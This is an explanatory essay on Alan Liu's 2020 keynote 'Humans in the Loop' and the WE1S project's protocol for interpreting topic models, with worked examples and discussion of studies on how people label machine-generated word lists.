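# Alan Liu's "Humans in the Loop": humanities interpretation and machine learning

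## The 2020 keynote and the question it asked

*Humans in the Loop: Humanities Hermeneutics and Machine Learning* is a lecture by Alan Liu about how people interpret the output of machine-learning systems and what they learn from it. Liu gave it on 6 March 2020 in Paderborn, Germany, as the closing keynote of DHd2020, the seventh annual conference of the German-speaking association for digital humanities. Scholars in this field use computers to study literature, history and art.

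Liu is a literary scholar who taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 1987 to 2025. According to his website, he began in British Romantic literature and published his first book, on Wordsworth, in 1989. He turned to information culture in 1994, when he created Voice of the Shuttle, a web directory for humanities research. From 2017 to 2021 he led WhatEvery1Says (WE1S), a computational study of how the public talks about the humanities, with a $1.1 million grant from the Mellon Foundation.

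The conference's motto was *Spielräume*, German for room to move or play, here between modelling and interpretation. In the programme booklet, DHd's *Programm 7. Jahrestagung des Verbands Digital Humanities im deutschsprachigen Raum* (2020), the local organisers Michaela Geierhos and Andreas Münzmay wrote that the humanities depend on the room for interpretation that texts, images and music leave open. They asked what happens when digital humanists try to formalise that room to work with it, and whether this is possible at all. They also asked how far "data" already rest on somebody's selective perception, and what is lost along a seemingly logical chain of processing. They thought the spread of machine learning made these questions urgent. Hodel also linked machine learning to interpretation when introducing a panel the day before Liu spoke, observing in *Maschinelles Lernen in den Geisteswissenschaften*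 that the processes algorithms take over resemble the procedures of understanding that humanists call hermeneutics.

### Reading a computation

Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation, first of texts such as scripture and law, and later of human expression in general. Modern hermeneutics is also a theory of understanding itself, which *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) presents as a historical, dialogical event. This means roughly that readers start from the assumptions of their own time and revise them as they read.

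Distant reading is the study of large numbers of texts by computation. Close reading, its opposite, is the slow attention to the wording of a single text that literature departments teach. Liu's problem arises because distant reading involves two readings. A program processes a corpus (a collection of texts assembled for study), and then somebody has to interpret the output.

Computer scientists study part of this problem under the names interpretability and explainability, research fields concerned with making a machine-learning model's workings or outputs understandable to people. Offert and Bell (2020), in *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods*, treat the two as one field. They define a model as interpretable if it can provide human-understandable explanations for its decisions, predictions or classifications, either by design or with external tools.

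One of Offert and Bell's experiments shows why an explanation still needs interpretation. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and generated pictures of the visual features that most strongly activate the part of the network that detects fences. The pictures contained the lattice of a fence, but also what looked like confined people. Offert and Bell found that between 1% and 5% of the 1,300 training images show people behind fences, so for this classifier a person behind a fence makes an image more fence-like. The technique produced the pictures, but people with some knowledge of the culture had to recognise the figures as confined and trace them to the habits of stock-photo databases and hobby photographers. No visualisation tool performs this second step, which is hermeneutic in the ordinary sense.

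Liu's own example was a different kind of model. A topic model is a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. Its core is one formula:

p(word | document) = sum over topics of p(word | topic) × p(topic | document)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a word in a document is the sum, over all topics, of the word's probability within the topic multiplied by the topic's share of the document.

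A hypothetical newspaper article might be 70% a "museum" topic and 30% a "university" topic. If the word "student" has probability 0.001 in the museum topic and 0.04 in the university topic, the museum topic contributes 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 and the university topic 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012. The total is 0.0127, or about 13 occurrences per thousand words. About 94% of those occurrences come from the university topic, although it makes up only 30% of the article.

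In practice nobody knows the topics beforehand, so an algorithm works backwards from the articles' word counts to find topics and mixtures that would make those counts probable. The result is a numbered list of topics, each with its words ranked by probability. The algorithm doesn't supply names such as "museum" or "university". A person sees "student", "campus" and "faculty" near the top of topic 17 and decides that the topic is about universities, though it might instead be about tuition or campus protests. The amount of material makes interpretation harder. A model with 100 topics and a million articles contains 100 million topic proportions, and WE1S was analysing millions of newspaper articles that mention the humanities.

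### The questions in the abstract

Liu opens the lecture's abstract by claiming that machine learning creates "fundamental hermeneutical problems", as the rise of interpretability and explainability research indicates, and that one of its least understood aspects is "how humans learn from machine learning". Most research in the area instead concerns how machines learn from data that people provide. Liu offers no evidence for "least understood" in the abstract, and it is hard to say what would settle the matter. As a claim about his own field, it was fair enough. Offert and Bell, writing the same year, called interest in interpretable machine learning among digital humanists "marginal" and listed Liu among the few exceptions. By their account, computer scientists were already borrowing from psychology, philosophy and sociology to define words like "interpretation" and "representation".

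Liu then asks four questions, each building on the one before. The first is how an individual, team, organization or society "reads" distant reading when complex algorithms perform it on immense datasets. He does not explain how these readers differ, but they clearly do. One person can glance at a list of words and label it "universities". A team has to agree on the label, or at least keep track of the disagreement, and most of society will only read about the finding in a newspaper, without seeing the model.

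Next he asks whether interpretive methods familiar to the humanities apply here at all. These include traditional ways of moving between the general and the particular, the abstract and the concrete, or a structure and an event, and of weighing sameness against difference. They also include the methods of poststructuralism, which came out of French theory in the late 1960s and distrusts any fixed structure of meaning. There is an obvious case that such methods apply, since a topic is a general pattern, an article is a specific instance, and critics have long practice in arguing from one to the other. But critics normally reach the general through particulars they have read, while a topic comes from counts across documents that, for the most part, no one on the project has opened. It is far from clear whether the critics' skill carries over when they haven't read the particulars.

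The third and most demanding question is whether humanists could apply their traditions with enough "explicitness, standardization, and reproducibility" to engage with the play in computation. Liu takes up the conference motto here, using "play" in its mechanical sense, as in the play of a rope, wiggle room, or the tolerance of a machine part (how far the part can deviate while the machine still works). Topic models have this kind of slack. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and because the usual algorithms start by assigning words to topics at random, two runs on the same articles can return somewhat different results. Readers who cannot explain how they got from a word list to a conclusion cannot tell whether the conclusion reflects the newspapers or the slack in the model.

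Liu had been working toward this demand since at least March 2018, when he asked in a Helsinki keynote whether digital humanities projects could make the provenance of their data and the steps of their analysis transparent enough for others to reproduce or adapt. He took sciences that run their experiments on computers as a model, but also asked how the humanities should differ from them. The Helsinki keynote covered the whole project, from collecting texts to interpreting them. The Paderborn abstract concentrates on interpretation, and its example is the Interpretation Protocol, a written procedure for reading topic models that Liu was then developing for WE1S.

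Literary critics tend to earn credit for readings that nobody else would have produced, so a standard method that leads every reader to the same conclusion might remove what made the reading worth having. But standardizing interpretation could mean only that the procedure has to be reproducible. Two people could then follow the same steps, disagree, and see exactly where they diverged. Liu's abstract doesn't settle which he means, though requiring only a reproducible procedure seems much easier to defend.

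The other worry is who sets the standard. Julia Flanders, a specialist in data modelling at Northeastern University, opened the conference three days earlier with *From Modeling to Interpretation* (2020), in which she argued that the authoritative "we" behind an information standard leaves out the publics who most need recognition. She was speaking of archives and data models, but a standard way of reading a topic model also has a "we" behind it. Liu includes "society" among his readers but does not say whether society would help write the procedure.

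His last question is how "the hermeneutics of the humanities themselves" might change if humanists can bring their methods to machine learning in this explicit form. He points to new ideas about wholes and parts, representation, and similarity and difference. Liu (2016) had already asked, in *Key Trends in Digital Humanities*, a talk at Chapel Hill, how topic modeling, mapping and other digital methods make a difference to the idea of the humanities, "and vice versa". By 2020 he was addressing machine learning itself and could connect his question to computer scientists' research on interpretability. In the WE1S project's bibliography, the heading for interpretability and explainability cross-references the interpretation of topic models.

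### Which human, in which loop

"Human in the loop" was already a stock phrase in engineering when Liu used it, and people use it for at least three roles.

In discussions of autonomous weapons and automated decisions, the human in the loop is an approver, who allows or stops a strike or loan refusal that the system proposes. In machine-learning practice, the phrase more often means a trainer, who labels examples or corrects mistakes during training, often in cases where the model's predictions are least certain. The third role is that of an interpreter, who works out what a model's results mean and may learn something or come to believe something false.

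Liu uses the phrase "humans in the loop" only in his title and never defines it in the abstract, but the rest of the text suggests quite clearly that he means interpreters. The people he describes "read" and "learn from" machine learning, and none of them approves, vetoes, labels or corrects anything. Only his remark that humanistic traditions of interpretation can "contribute to machine learning" might suggest trainers, since it could mean improving the models. His example of topic models is evidence against that reading. Standard topic models learn without labels from people, and he was developing a protocol for interpreting them.

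The loop also differs depending on the human's role. An approver or a trainer acts on the machine, and the loop closes when the system's behaviour changes. When the human is an interpreter, the person changes first and may then ask different questions of the corpus or build another model. Liu's conditional question about the humanities is consistent with this, since it concerns a change on the human side. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* describes a similar "AI-mediated interpretive loop" between users and today's language models, and states explicitly that it does not attribute hermeneutic understanding to the models.

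The keynote is therefore not a case for human oversight in the approver's sense, since a person may understand a model's results thoroughly without having the power to stop anything, and an official with a veto may have no idea what the output means.

### What survives of the lecture

The abstract is the only text of the lecture that Liu has published. It appeared in the conference proceedings, DHd's *Book of Abstracts* (2020). The record for *Humans in the Loop* on Zenodo, an open archive, is dated 20 February 2020, about two weeks before he spoke, so the abstract describes what he planned to say. He later posted the same abstract on his own website with a link to a video of the lecture, which suggests that he still thought it a fair description. He did not post slides or a transcript with it, though he has posted slides for at least one later talk. His curriculum vitae of March 2026 lists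 the keynote among his lectures but no article or chapter with that title.

Reports by others add very little. Twelve days after the conference closed, IZdigital (2020), the digital humanities centre at Erlangen-Nuremberg, published an account that covers Flanders's opening keynote but does not mention Liu. Offert and Bell, who also gave a paper in Paderborn, mention him in one sentence, saying that his recent work concerns methods that allow a "close reading of distant reading". They put this phrase, which describes the interpreter's role well, in quotation marks and cite the keynote, so it may well be Liu's own, but it does not appear in the abstract.

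The abstract does not use the words "accountability" or "responsibility" either. Explicitness and reproducibility would help anyone hold an interpreter to account, because they let others check the interpreter's work. But accountability also requires a particular person or body who must answer for the result, and Liu's abstract does not address to whom they must answer.

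## A written procedure for reading topic models

WE1S began in 2013 as a pilot project at Santa Barbara, four years before the Mellon grant. Its parent was 4Humanities, an initiative by digital humanists to defend the humanities in public. WE1S was meant to give these advocates evidence about how the media talk about the humanities, in place of the familiar clichés. *What Everyone Says* (Liu, Droge and colleagues, 2022, in *Daedalus*) reports that the project gathered 1,028,629 English-language news documents, mostly published after 2000, from 1,053 American and 437 international sources. It collected them by searching for the word "humanities" and, for some purposes, for terms such as "liberal arts" and "science". For comparison, it also gathered a random sample of 1.38 million documents from the same sources. Nearly a hundred people worked on the project, 76 of them student research assistants,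 so readers with different training had to interpret the same models.

In *WE1S pioneers an "interpretation protocol" for guiding how humans learn*, a one-page card for the project's website, Liu (2019) wrote that much research using machine learning resembles an "abracadabra magic trick", in which the researcher looks into a black box, announces, "Trust me. This is the pattern or meaning I see in the results," and then shows one graph and a cherry-picked example. The complaint seems fair, because in a million documents somebody can find an article to illustrate almost any reading of a topic. A single article that fits is therefore very weak evidence.

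The remedy was the Interpretation Protocol, a set of questionnaires in which researchers record how they reach their conclusions. WE1S argued in its *Topic Model Interpretation Protocol* (2019) that publishing the technical workflow is not enough, because "machine-to-human and human-to-human interpretive steps" stay hidden. Labelling a word list is a machine-to-human step, and agreeing on the label as a team is presumably a human-to-human one. WE1S offered the protocol as a pattern for other projects to adapt, not as the definitive way to read topic models.

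Liu named grounded theory as a precedent. In this social-science method, set out by Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss in 1967, researchers build conclusions from data through repeated coding and note-taking. *Comparing Grounded Theory and Topic Modeling* (Baumer, Mimno and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with ordinary theory testing, where researchers state a theory, collect data, analyse them and accept or reject the theory. In grounded theory, researchers analyse data while still collecting them, and use provisional ideas to decide what to collect next. WE1S adopted the repeated note-taking more than the repeated collecting, since its questionnaires start from a finished model.

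Baumer and colleagues write that two researchers who independently follow grounded theory should be expected to get different results. The method's defenders look for rigour in the debate between researchers who can compare their conclusions. If the protocol follows this precedent, the reproducibility that Liu asked for in Paderborn would apply to the procedure and not to the answers.

### The modules

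Version 2.0 of the protocol dates from June 2019. It consists of separate modules, which WE1S compares to Lego blocks:

| Module | Task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Train the user (missing) |
| 1 | Take an overview of the model |
| 2 | Find representative topics |
| 3.a, 3.b, 3.c | Analyse a topic, a cluster of topics or a keyword |
| 4.a, 4.c | Compare sets of topics or two keywords |
| 5 | Compare two parts of the corpus (missing) |
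| 6 | Compare two topic models |
| 7 | Analyse and synthesise the results |
| X | Make and document a workflow of one's own |
| Y | Document additional methods and tools |
| Z | Add steps for interpreting as a group |
| Report | Write the research report |

Researchers choose the modules that suit their question and run them in sequence or in parallel. Someone studying the word "crisis" might start with an overview in Module 1, analyse the keyword with 3.c, look closely at one topic with 3.a, and then synthesise the notes and write the report. Modules X and Y are at the edge of the scheme, but they are important because research rarely keeps to a plan and an undocumented detour would leave a gap in the record.

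WE1S's flowchart marks Modules 0 and 5 as still to be created. The flowchart's page also links to files the project deposited in June 2021, so WE1S probably never built the modules. Module 5 is the more serious loss because it would have compared one part of the corpus with the whole, one period with another, or the humanities articles with a "random" corpus. Without the last comparison, a researcher who finds that articles mentioning the humanities are full of campus events can't tell whether newspapers in general are too.

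### One exercise, step by step

WE1S's *Module 4.a* is the questionnaire for comparing sets of topics. It is 89 pages long in print, mainly because it repeats the same questions for each of four possible sets. WE1S opens it with a policy borrowed from "open-notebook science", the practice of sharing research notes as well as finished results. Researchers should write everything as if it could become part of a public record, taking care with tone, privacy and copyright. But their writing may be tentative, speculative and messy, and they can leave the polishing for the report.

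Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newspapers write differently about the sciences and the humanities. The steps below come from WE1S, but the researcher's answers are invented for illustration.

The researcher first enters her name, the date, the model, her research question and any modules she has already completed for that question. The model in WE1S's sample entry has 200 topics and covers top US newspapers. She must also "operationalize" the question, meaning restate it so that she can answer it by examining the model. She writes, "Do science topics have more names of physical things among their top words than humanities topics do?"

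Next she defines her sets. She can have up to four but needs only two, "science" and "humanities". Both are homogeneous, WE1S's term for a set whose topics all relate to one concept or one part of the corpus. She could instead have put science and humanities topics into one heterogeneous set, joined by a common factor such as a shared keyword. She would then have marked each topic 1 or 2 for its category, or 1.5 if it fell in between.

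For each set, she lists up to ten representative topics and notes why she chose them. She takes the ten topics with the greatest weight in the corpus that have "science" or "scientists" among their top twenty words, and does the same for "humanities". She gives every topic a label of one to three words and can add notes. For example, she labels Topic 41 "genetics" because it has "cells", "gene" and "researchers" near the top, and Topic 153 "obituaries" because it has "survived", "daughter" and "professor".

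After labelling each set, she writes an observation with two parts, a "more-or-less objective description" in which she has high confidence and a more tentative interpretation. She notes that seven of the ten science topics have names of physical things among their top words, and suggests that newspapers present science through its objects. She counts two such topics for the humanities, and suggests that newspapers present the humanities through occasions such as lectures and funerals. Other modules carry an editable running note from one step to the next. WE1S found this too complicated for the branches of Module 4.a, so she keeps a temporary copy of her notes until the survey displays all her observations together. She then writes a concluding observation on the two sets.

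Before she finishes, WE1S asks her for any research takeaways she could use in a report, such as screenshots, word lists or excerpts from key articles. It also asks for "companion questions" to guard against tunnel vision. For example, WE1S suggests that somebody studying the "humanities crisis" should also ask what other crises the newspapers discuss. Our researcher might ask whether topics about the arts contain names of physical things. She rates her confidence at six out of ten and can suggest improvements to the module. She then saves a transcript of her answers in the team's folder and will later use it to write the report.

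The confidence scale is the weakest part of the design. Its ten points run from "Null Result (no confidence)" to "Valid Result (full confidence)", which confuses confidence with validity, since a researcher can be fully confident and still be wrong. It is also unclear which point she should choose if she is very confident that there is no difference between the sets.

Her conclusion has a larger problem that the module's questions might not catch. The model's name suggests that it covers newspaper articles that mention the humanities. If so, her "science" topics describe science as it appears in those articles, and science reporting in general may look quite different. To support her conclusion, she would need the random corpus and the missing Module 5, or another method that she documents in Module Y.

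Still, the record would help a colleague who repeated the exercise and found no difference. If both researchers had published only their conclusions, readers would see little more than a contradiction. Comparing the records might show that the colleague had chosen science topics by another rule, and that the disagreement began before anyone wrote a label. The protocol lets others check how a researcher reached a conclusion. It doesn't establish whose rule was better, and two researchers who agree at every step may both be wrong about the newspapers.

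### One label or several

Some of the project's members had doubts about labelling before version 2.0 existed. In *A Literary Theory Interpretive Protocol for WE1S*, Brummet, Carassai and colleagues (2018) objected that advice to "find patterns" in a word list assumes there is a "right" label that will emerge if the reader looks hard enough. Their informal trials with this advice went badly. They concluded that a list of words has no coherence in isolation and that readers supply whatever connects the words.

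Their alternative was for researchers to state openly the perspective they bring to the topics. Researchers would rank the topics by their share of the corpus and keep the largest until these covered more than half of it, which often took about 10 topics out of 50. They would then reflect on their research interests and label each topic from a declared theoretical position. For example, a feminist reader would look for gender and inequality, a structuralist for symmetries and contrasts, and a poststructuralist for conflict and fragmentation.

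Module 4.a partly answers the objection. The researcher has to record her question and her reasons for selecting topics, and she keeps description separate from interpretation. Module Z provides for group work. But Module 4.a has no field for a theoretical position, and each topic gets one short label. If one person labels topic 17 "universities" and another labels it "student debt", both readings are recorded only if both people fill in the questionnaire or one of them writes the alternative in the notes.

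Brummet and colleagues partly share this problem, because they also ask for a single label per topic. They expect labels from different theories to differ "slightly but not radically", which is surprisingly little given their view that the reader supplies the coherence. They don't test how much readers actually differ.

### How people read word lists

Researchers have studied how people interpret topic models experimentally since at least 2009, when Jonathan Chang and colleagues published *Reading Tea Leaves*. They added an "intruder" word to a topic's word list and asked people to spot it. In a list such as "student, campus, faculty, dean, penguin", "penguin" is obviously the intruder, which counts as evidence that the other words belong together.

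Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, object that this test measures whether a topic's words cohere, not what people take them to mean. They cite two topics from a survey on immigration that share five words. The survey's researchers labelled one "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". Spotting an intruder in either list would not help confirm those labels.

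In their own study, Hingmire and colleagues recruited 36 people and gave each five topics to interpret. Twelve people with experience of language technology read topics from research papers in that field, 14 read topics from US Senate speeches, and 10 with experience of software design read topics from an online programming forum. For each topic, participants saw the 25 most probable words, rated their agreement with ten statements (such as "This topic is easy to label") from 0 to 100, wrote a label and explained their reasoning. This produced 180 interpretations of 15 topics.

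The reliability of the ratings was poor or moderate for 8 of the 15 topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.45 for a Senate topic about freedom to 0.96 for one about student loans. These figures flatter the individual reader, because they describe the average of a whole group's ratings, and averages are steadier than single opinions. The standard conversion for a group of *k* people is:

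single-reader reliability = group reliability ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × group reliability)

With 14 readers, a coefficient of 0.45 becomes about 0.06 for a single reader, and 0.96 becomes about 0.63. One reader's ratings of the freedom topic therefore barely predict another's, while ratings of the student loans topic predict them fairly well. The coefficient covers only the ratings, so the evidence on the labels is what the readers wrote.

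The freedom topic's list began with "freedom" and "religious" and had "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One reader focused on the first two words, chose the label "Religious Freedom in American Government" and wondered whether "cuba" belonged there. Another focused on "cuban", "war" and "freedom" and chose "Spanish-American War", though the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017. Hingmire and colleagues explain such cases by anchoring and adjustment, in which people fix on a few words that stand out to them and then fit the rest around those. What stands out depends on their experience, on recent news and sometimes on the order of the list. One reader said a different term at the top might have changed the label.

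This evidence weakens the idea of one right label much more than it weakens the protocol, but it does expose a gap in the protocol. Module 4.a has a separate step for recording why a researcher chose her topics, but her reasons for a label go into the optional notes, even though the label is where the study found people diverging. Anyone who anchors on the wrong word in Module 4.a will carry the mistake into the observations she records. Hingmire and colleagues propose "Topic Cards" that would record every reader's label and rationale, the reader's background, and how sensitive the results are to the interpretation. Those fields would be easy to add to the protocol.

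The study is a limited guide to how trained researchers read topics. Its readers were a convenience sample, partly from a paid online panel, and only one author analysed their 180 explanations. The readers saw only word lists, whereas WE1S's researchers also had visualisation tools and could look up articles. Access to articles probably matters a good deal. Across the 15 topics, the more people felt they needed to see the documents, the less they expected others to share their interpretation (a correlation of −0.9). Yet Module 4.a doesn't require researchers to read the articles behind a topic.

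For *My Very Subjective Human Interpretation* (2025), Schofield, Wu and colleagues interviewed 15 experienced users of topic models in the summer of 2020, each about a project of their own. Seven came from the humanities, five from the social sciences and three from industry. They had expected to go straight from collecting texts to analysing the model, but when a topic looked strange, they repeatedly went back to clean the texts again or change the model's settings. This often went on for months, and in some cases for over a year.

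Every interviewee described working out how many topics to use, and 13 described removing words before training. These choices affect what there is to interpret. One participant remarked that anybody who wants a topic model to show that *Moby Dick* is about whales can arrange it. Another valued the model as a check on a "very subjective" reading of Twitter, so human judgement and the model can each be used to correct the other. The interviews rely on the memories of 15 volunteers, but they suggest a limit of Module 4.a that better questions about labels would not remove. The module's record begins with the name of a finished model, when other people may already have made many of the important decisions. A reader who wants to check those decisions also needs the project's technical documentation. Module 6 could help, since a pattern that appears in two different models is less likely to come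 from the settings of one.

### From the questionnaires to the findings

Neither of the 2025 studies tested the protocol. A direct test would give two groups the same model, let only one of them use the protocol, and see whether outsiders could trace that group's disagreements more easily. WE1S reports no such trial on the protocol's page or in WE1S (2021), the public deposit of the files, and names no outside project that has used them. It invited others to adapt the questionnaires, but that would take some work because the instructions refer throughout to the project's own materials. The original surveys also need a licence for the commercial platform Qualtrics, though WE1S supplies Word versions.

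The protocol's effects may also show in WE1S's published findings. Liu and colleagues report that in a random sample of articles from top US newspapers, 2% mention the humanities and 7% mention the sciences. The "humanities crisis" that preoccupies academics rarely appears outside college journalism. The humanities appear instead in coverage of ordinary life, such as event listings, wedding announcements and obituaries. Science news is full of things such as exoplanets and genes, while humanities news tends to announce professors' talks. Liu and colleagues also found little coverage linking the humanities to underrepresented social groups, though they want more material to test this.

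Several of these findings do not depend on reading topics. The percentages come from counts, and the evidence for family words such as "wife" and "son" in articles that mention the humanities comes from keyphrase extraction and the Wilcoxon rank sum test, which identifies words significantly more common in one group of documents than in another. WE1S published this material separately as *Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test and Keyphrase Extraction Data* (2021).

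The endnotes of the *Daedalus* article are unusually thorough, and they let a reader catch at least one weak comparison. Liu and colleagues write that documents mentioning the sciences outnumber those mentioning the humanities by about 25 to 1, yet about as many obituaries mention one as the other. According to the notes, the 25 to 1 ratio comes from one collection and the obituary counts (407 for the sciences, 476 for the humanities) from another. In that second collection, 7% of documents mention the sciences and 2% mention the humanities, a ratio of only about 3.5 to 1. The humanities are still overrepresented in obituaries, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

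Claims that do rest on interpreting topics can't be traced as far. The notes cite one-page "key finding" cards, individual topics and sometimes particular newspaper articles, but not the Interpretation Protocol or any completed questionnaire. The team may well have used such records in writing the cards. But a reader who follows the claim that job-oriented defences of the humanities are vague will find only topic 22 of a 100-topic model and two of the articles behind it. The notes don't explain why the team chose that topic, what else they considered or how confident they were.

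## What interpretation and machine learning change in each other

With the Interpretation Protocol, Liu wanted to bring the humanities' habits of interpretation to machine learning. In the keynote's abstract, he writes that machine learning also gives humanistic interpretation "fresh ideas" about three pairs: wholes and parts, "mimetic representation and probabilistic modeling", and similarity and difference, which he glosses as "identity and culture". He doesn't explain any of them. His other essays help with the second and third pairs, but readers mostly have to reconstruct how a topic model bears on them.

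### Wholes and parts

The first pair recalls the hermeneutic circle, the principle that readers understand a whole through its parts and the parts through the whole. For example, someone might read the first chapter of a novel as comedy, then reach a death in the fifth chapter, rethink the book, and realise that a joke in the first was a warning. The abstract does not mention the circle, but in a lecture on hermeneutics, "wholes and parts" very likely refers to it.

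Topic models involve a circle of their own. From a random start, one common algorithm, Gibbs sampling, goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them to a topic by chance, with odds that depend on two things:

chance of a topic ∝ topic's share of this document × word's share of this topic

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the formula leaves out some small constants. Suppose the algorithm reaches the word "collection" in an article where 60% of the other words currently belong to a museum topic and 40% to a university topic. If "collection" makes up 1% of the museum topic and 0.2% of the university topic, the two products are 0.006 and 0.0008, so the algorithm assigns the word to the museum topic with a probability of about 88%. This slightly changes the article's mixture and the topic's word list, which affect the next word's assignment. The algorithm keeps estimating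 the topics and mixtures from each other, and after many passes both become fairly stable.

But unlike a reader, the algorithm doesn't understand the words. It optimises a fit to their counts, and would work equally well if somebody replaced every word with a number. A reader can also revise the question, for example by deciding that the book is a memoir and not a novel, whereas the algorithm can't decide that 100 was the wrong number of topics or that documents are not mixtures of topics. A person has to reconsider those assumptions from outside the circle.

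In *AI Virtue*, a study of journal articles about artificial intelligence, Liu (2026) made two topic models of his 326 articles from the arts and humanities index, one with 22 topics and one with 40. The 22-topic model did better on the statistical measures. He concedes that the 40-topic model scores worse for coherence and other factors, but he judged its finer topics more interpretable. He may well be right, but he had to choose between a better fit and a better understanding, which are evidently different goals.

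Humanists might take a looser idea of how parts belong to wholes from the model's version of the hermeneutic circle. In the textbook case, a sentence belongs to a chapter and the chapter to a book, but in a topic model an article can belong 70% to one pattern and 30% to another, and nobody wrote either pattern. Critics are used to works that mix genres, but they rarely have to state the proportions.

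### Depicting and assigning probabilities

Mimetic representation is depiction. For example, a newspaper article about a museum's reopening depicts an event, and it can get the date wrong. A topic only assigns probabilities to words, such as 0.02 to "exhibition". That probability is not a statement about exhibitions, so nothing that happens in a museum could make it false.

"This topic is about museums" can mean that a reader recognises the topic's most probable words as museum vocabulary, or that articles with a large share of the topic mostly concern museums, which anyone can test by reading some of them. It can't mean that the topic describes museums or that newspapers approve of them. Standard topic models ignore word order, so "the museum sued the city" and "the city sued the museum" are the same input.

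In *Digital Humanities Diversity as Technical Problem*, a short conference talk, Liu (2018) objected to this loss in particular. Programmers call a text reduced to its word counts a "bag of words", but Liu argued that nobody speaks in isolation. When a politician claims to speak for taxpayers, it matters who is speaking to whom and who else is listening. A topic with "taxpayers" and "funding" near the top would not distinguish a taxpayer's complaint from a politician's complaint on taxpayers' behalf. Liu wanted digital humanists to work with rhetoric scholars and with sociologists who study social networks to bring the speakers back into the analysis.

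The usual way of displaying topics hides the probabilities as well. In *Interpretable Outputs*, Dobson (2021) looks at a well-known table that the computer scientist David Blei made from 17,000 articles in the journal *Science*. Blei printed each topic as a ranked list of words without numbers, so a reader can't tell how much more probable the first word is than the fifth. He labeled one topic "Genetics", which matches the fourth word on its list, after "human", "genome" and "dna". Dobson objects that the table doesn't show how Blei arrived at the label, not that the label is wrong.

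In a brief later essay, *Messages and Values in the Age of Machine Learning* (2023), Liu suggests how machine learning might change humanities interpretation. He writes that predictive models work in "semiotically non-understandable ways that perhaps most resemble how culture works". Semiotics is the study of signs, so he means that the models work without signs that anybody can read. In a similar way, newspapers print "museum" near "exhibition" thousands of times without any editor deciding that the words belong together. If Liu is right, humanists may have overestimated how much of culture is depiction. But he makes the remark only once, qualifies it with "perhaps", and offers no argument for it in the essay's closing paragraph.

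### Similarity and difference

A topic model also makes similarity something to calculate. Take three invented articles whose shares of a museum topic and a university topic are (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). A simple measure of the distance between two articles is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

- first and second: ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1
- first and third: ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6

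The result is the fraction of one article's topic mixture that would have to move to other topics to match the other article's mixture. It ranges from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for mixtures with no topic in common. A computer can calculate this for any two of a million articles, which no critic could do.

But the distance depends on the topics. Two articles could both have the mixture (0.7, 0.3) in a coarser model, so that the distance between them is zero. If a finer model divides the university topic into "tuition" and "campus protest", their mixtures could become (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), which are 0.3 apart.

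Comparing texts by their topic mixtures also ignores who is speaking. A curator's essay on an exhibition and a letter of protest from people whose ancestors made the objects could easily have the same mixture. The comparison can also make texts with the same meaning look different when they are in different languages. As Liu pointed out in 2018, most text analysis works on one language at a time. An ordinary topic model trained on an article and its Spanish translation could place them almost 1 apart because they share so few words.

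Liu (2020), in *Toward a Diversity Stack*, wanted digital humanists to treat problems like these as both technical and theoretical. He proposed replacing the field's image of itself as a "big tent" with room for everybody with that of a "stack", modelled on the layers of protocols that carry Internet traffic. Its crucial layers, from lowest to highest, deal with multilingualism, multimedia, unrepresentative corpora, the organisation of identity by place and period, and the theory of identity. The translated article is a problem of multilingualism, at the bottom of the stack, and the letter of protest is a problem for the theory of identity, at the top. If the analogy with the Internet holds, the upper layers depend on the lower ones, so no theory of identity can recover people whose newspapers were never in the corpus.

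WE1S was already working on the corpus layer. In 2018 Liu listed 13 facets of representativeness that the project was weighing, including ownership, circulation, political orientation and press freedom. All of them describe publications rather than the people whom the articles quote or discuss, so a corpus could be well balanced by these criteria and still contain very few of the protesters' letters. The neglect extended beyond WE1S. In the same issue of the journal *PMLA* as Liu's article, So and Roland (2020) observed that most scholars in the field had avoided using large-scale quantitative methods on questions of identity.

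The distance above may have a deeper problem, which is that it adds up differences one topic at a time. *Toward a Diversity Stack* cites the 1989 article in which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw set out intersectionality, the argument that discrimination against Black women can differ from the sum of discrimination against Black people and discrimination against women. If Crenshaw is right, a sum is the wrong kind of measure for identity, and adding more topics would not fix it. Liu does not draw this conclusion in his abstract, but it seems fair given the two works together.

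Calculated similarity can still teach humanists something about culture. Liu's example in 2018 was word embedding, a method that places words in a mathematical space according to which words appear near them. Such a model can complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what?", but it also reproduces the biases of the texts. If "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", that is quite good evidence about the people who wrote the texts, though not about nurses themselves.

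### Interpretation from a blank slate

Liu had worked out the two-way relation between interpreter and machine seven years before the keynote, in *The Meaning of the Digital Humanities* (2013). That paper examines a study of 2,958 British novels from 1785 to 1895 by Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac of the Stanford Literary Lab. Their program, Correlator, took a "seed" word and found other words whose frequency rose and fell with it from decade to decade. Seeds such as "modesty" and "reason" led to a large group of abstract, moralising words that declined over the century. The seed "hard" led to a large group of concrete words that became more common, including action verbs, colours and parts of the body. Heuser and Le-Khac linked both trends to the move from small communities, where people watched one another's conduct, to the city.

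Liu named the ideal behind such work "tabula rasa interpretation", after the Latin for a blank slate. In this ideal, the machine finds a pattern with no human concept to guide it, and people interpret the pattern afterwards. Liu doubted that this is possible. He argued that interpreters can't recognise a signal as a signal unless they already have some idea of where it would fit among the meanings they know. For example, a reader without any notion of social restraint would see "gentle", "vanity" and "reserve" only as three words in a list.

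Liu found evidence in the study itself that human judgement about meaning entered before the final interpretation. Some of Correlator's word groups included stray words or lacked relevant ones, so Heuser and Le-Khac used the *Historical Thesaurus of the Oxford English Dictionary* to filter and expand them. But when Liu looked into how the thesaurus was made, he found the same ideal. Its editors, who began in 1965 by sorting words on paper slips, wanted their categories to "emerge" from the data and refused to impose a scheme in advance.

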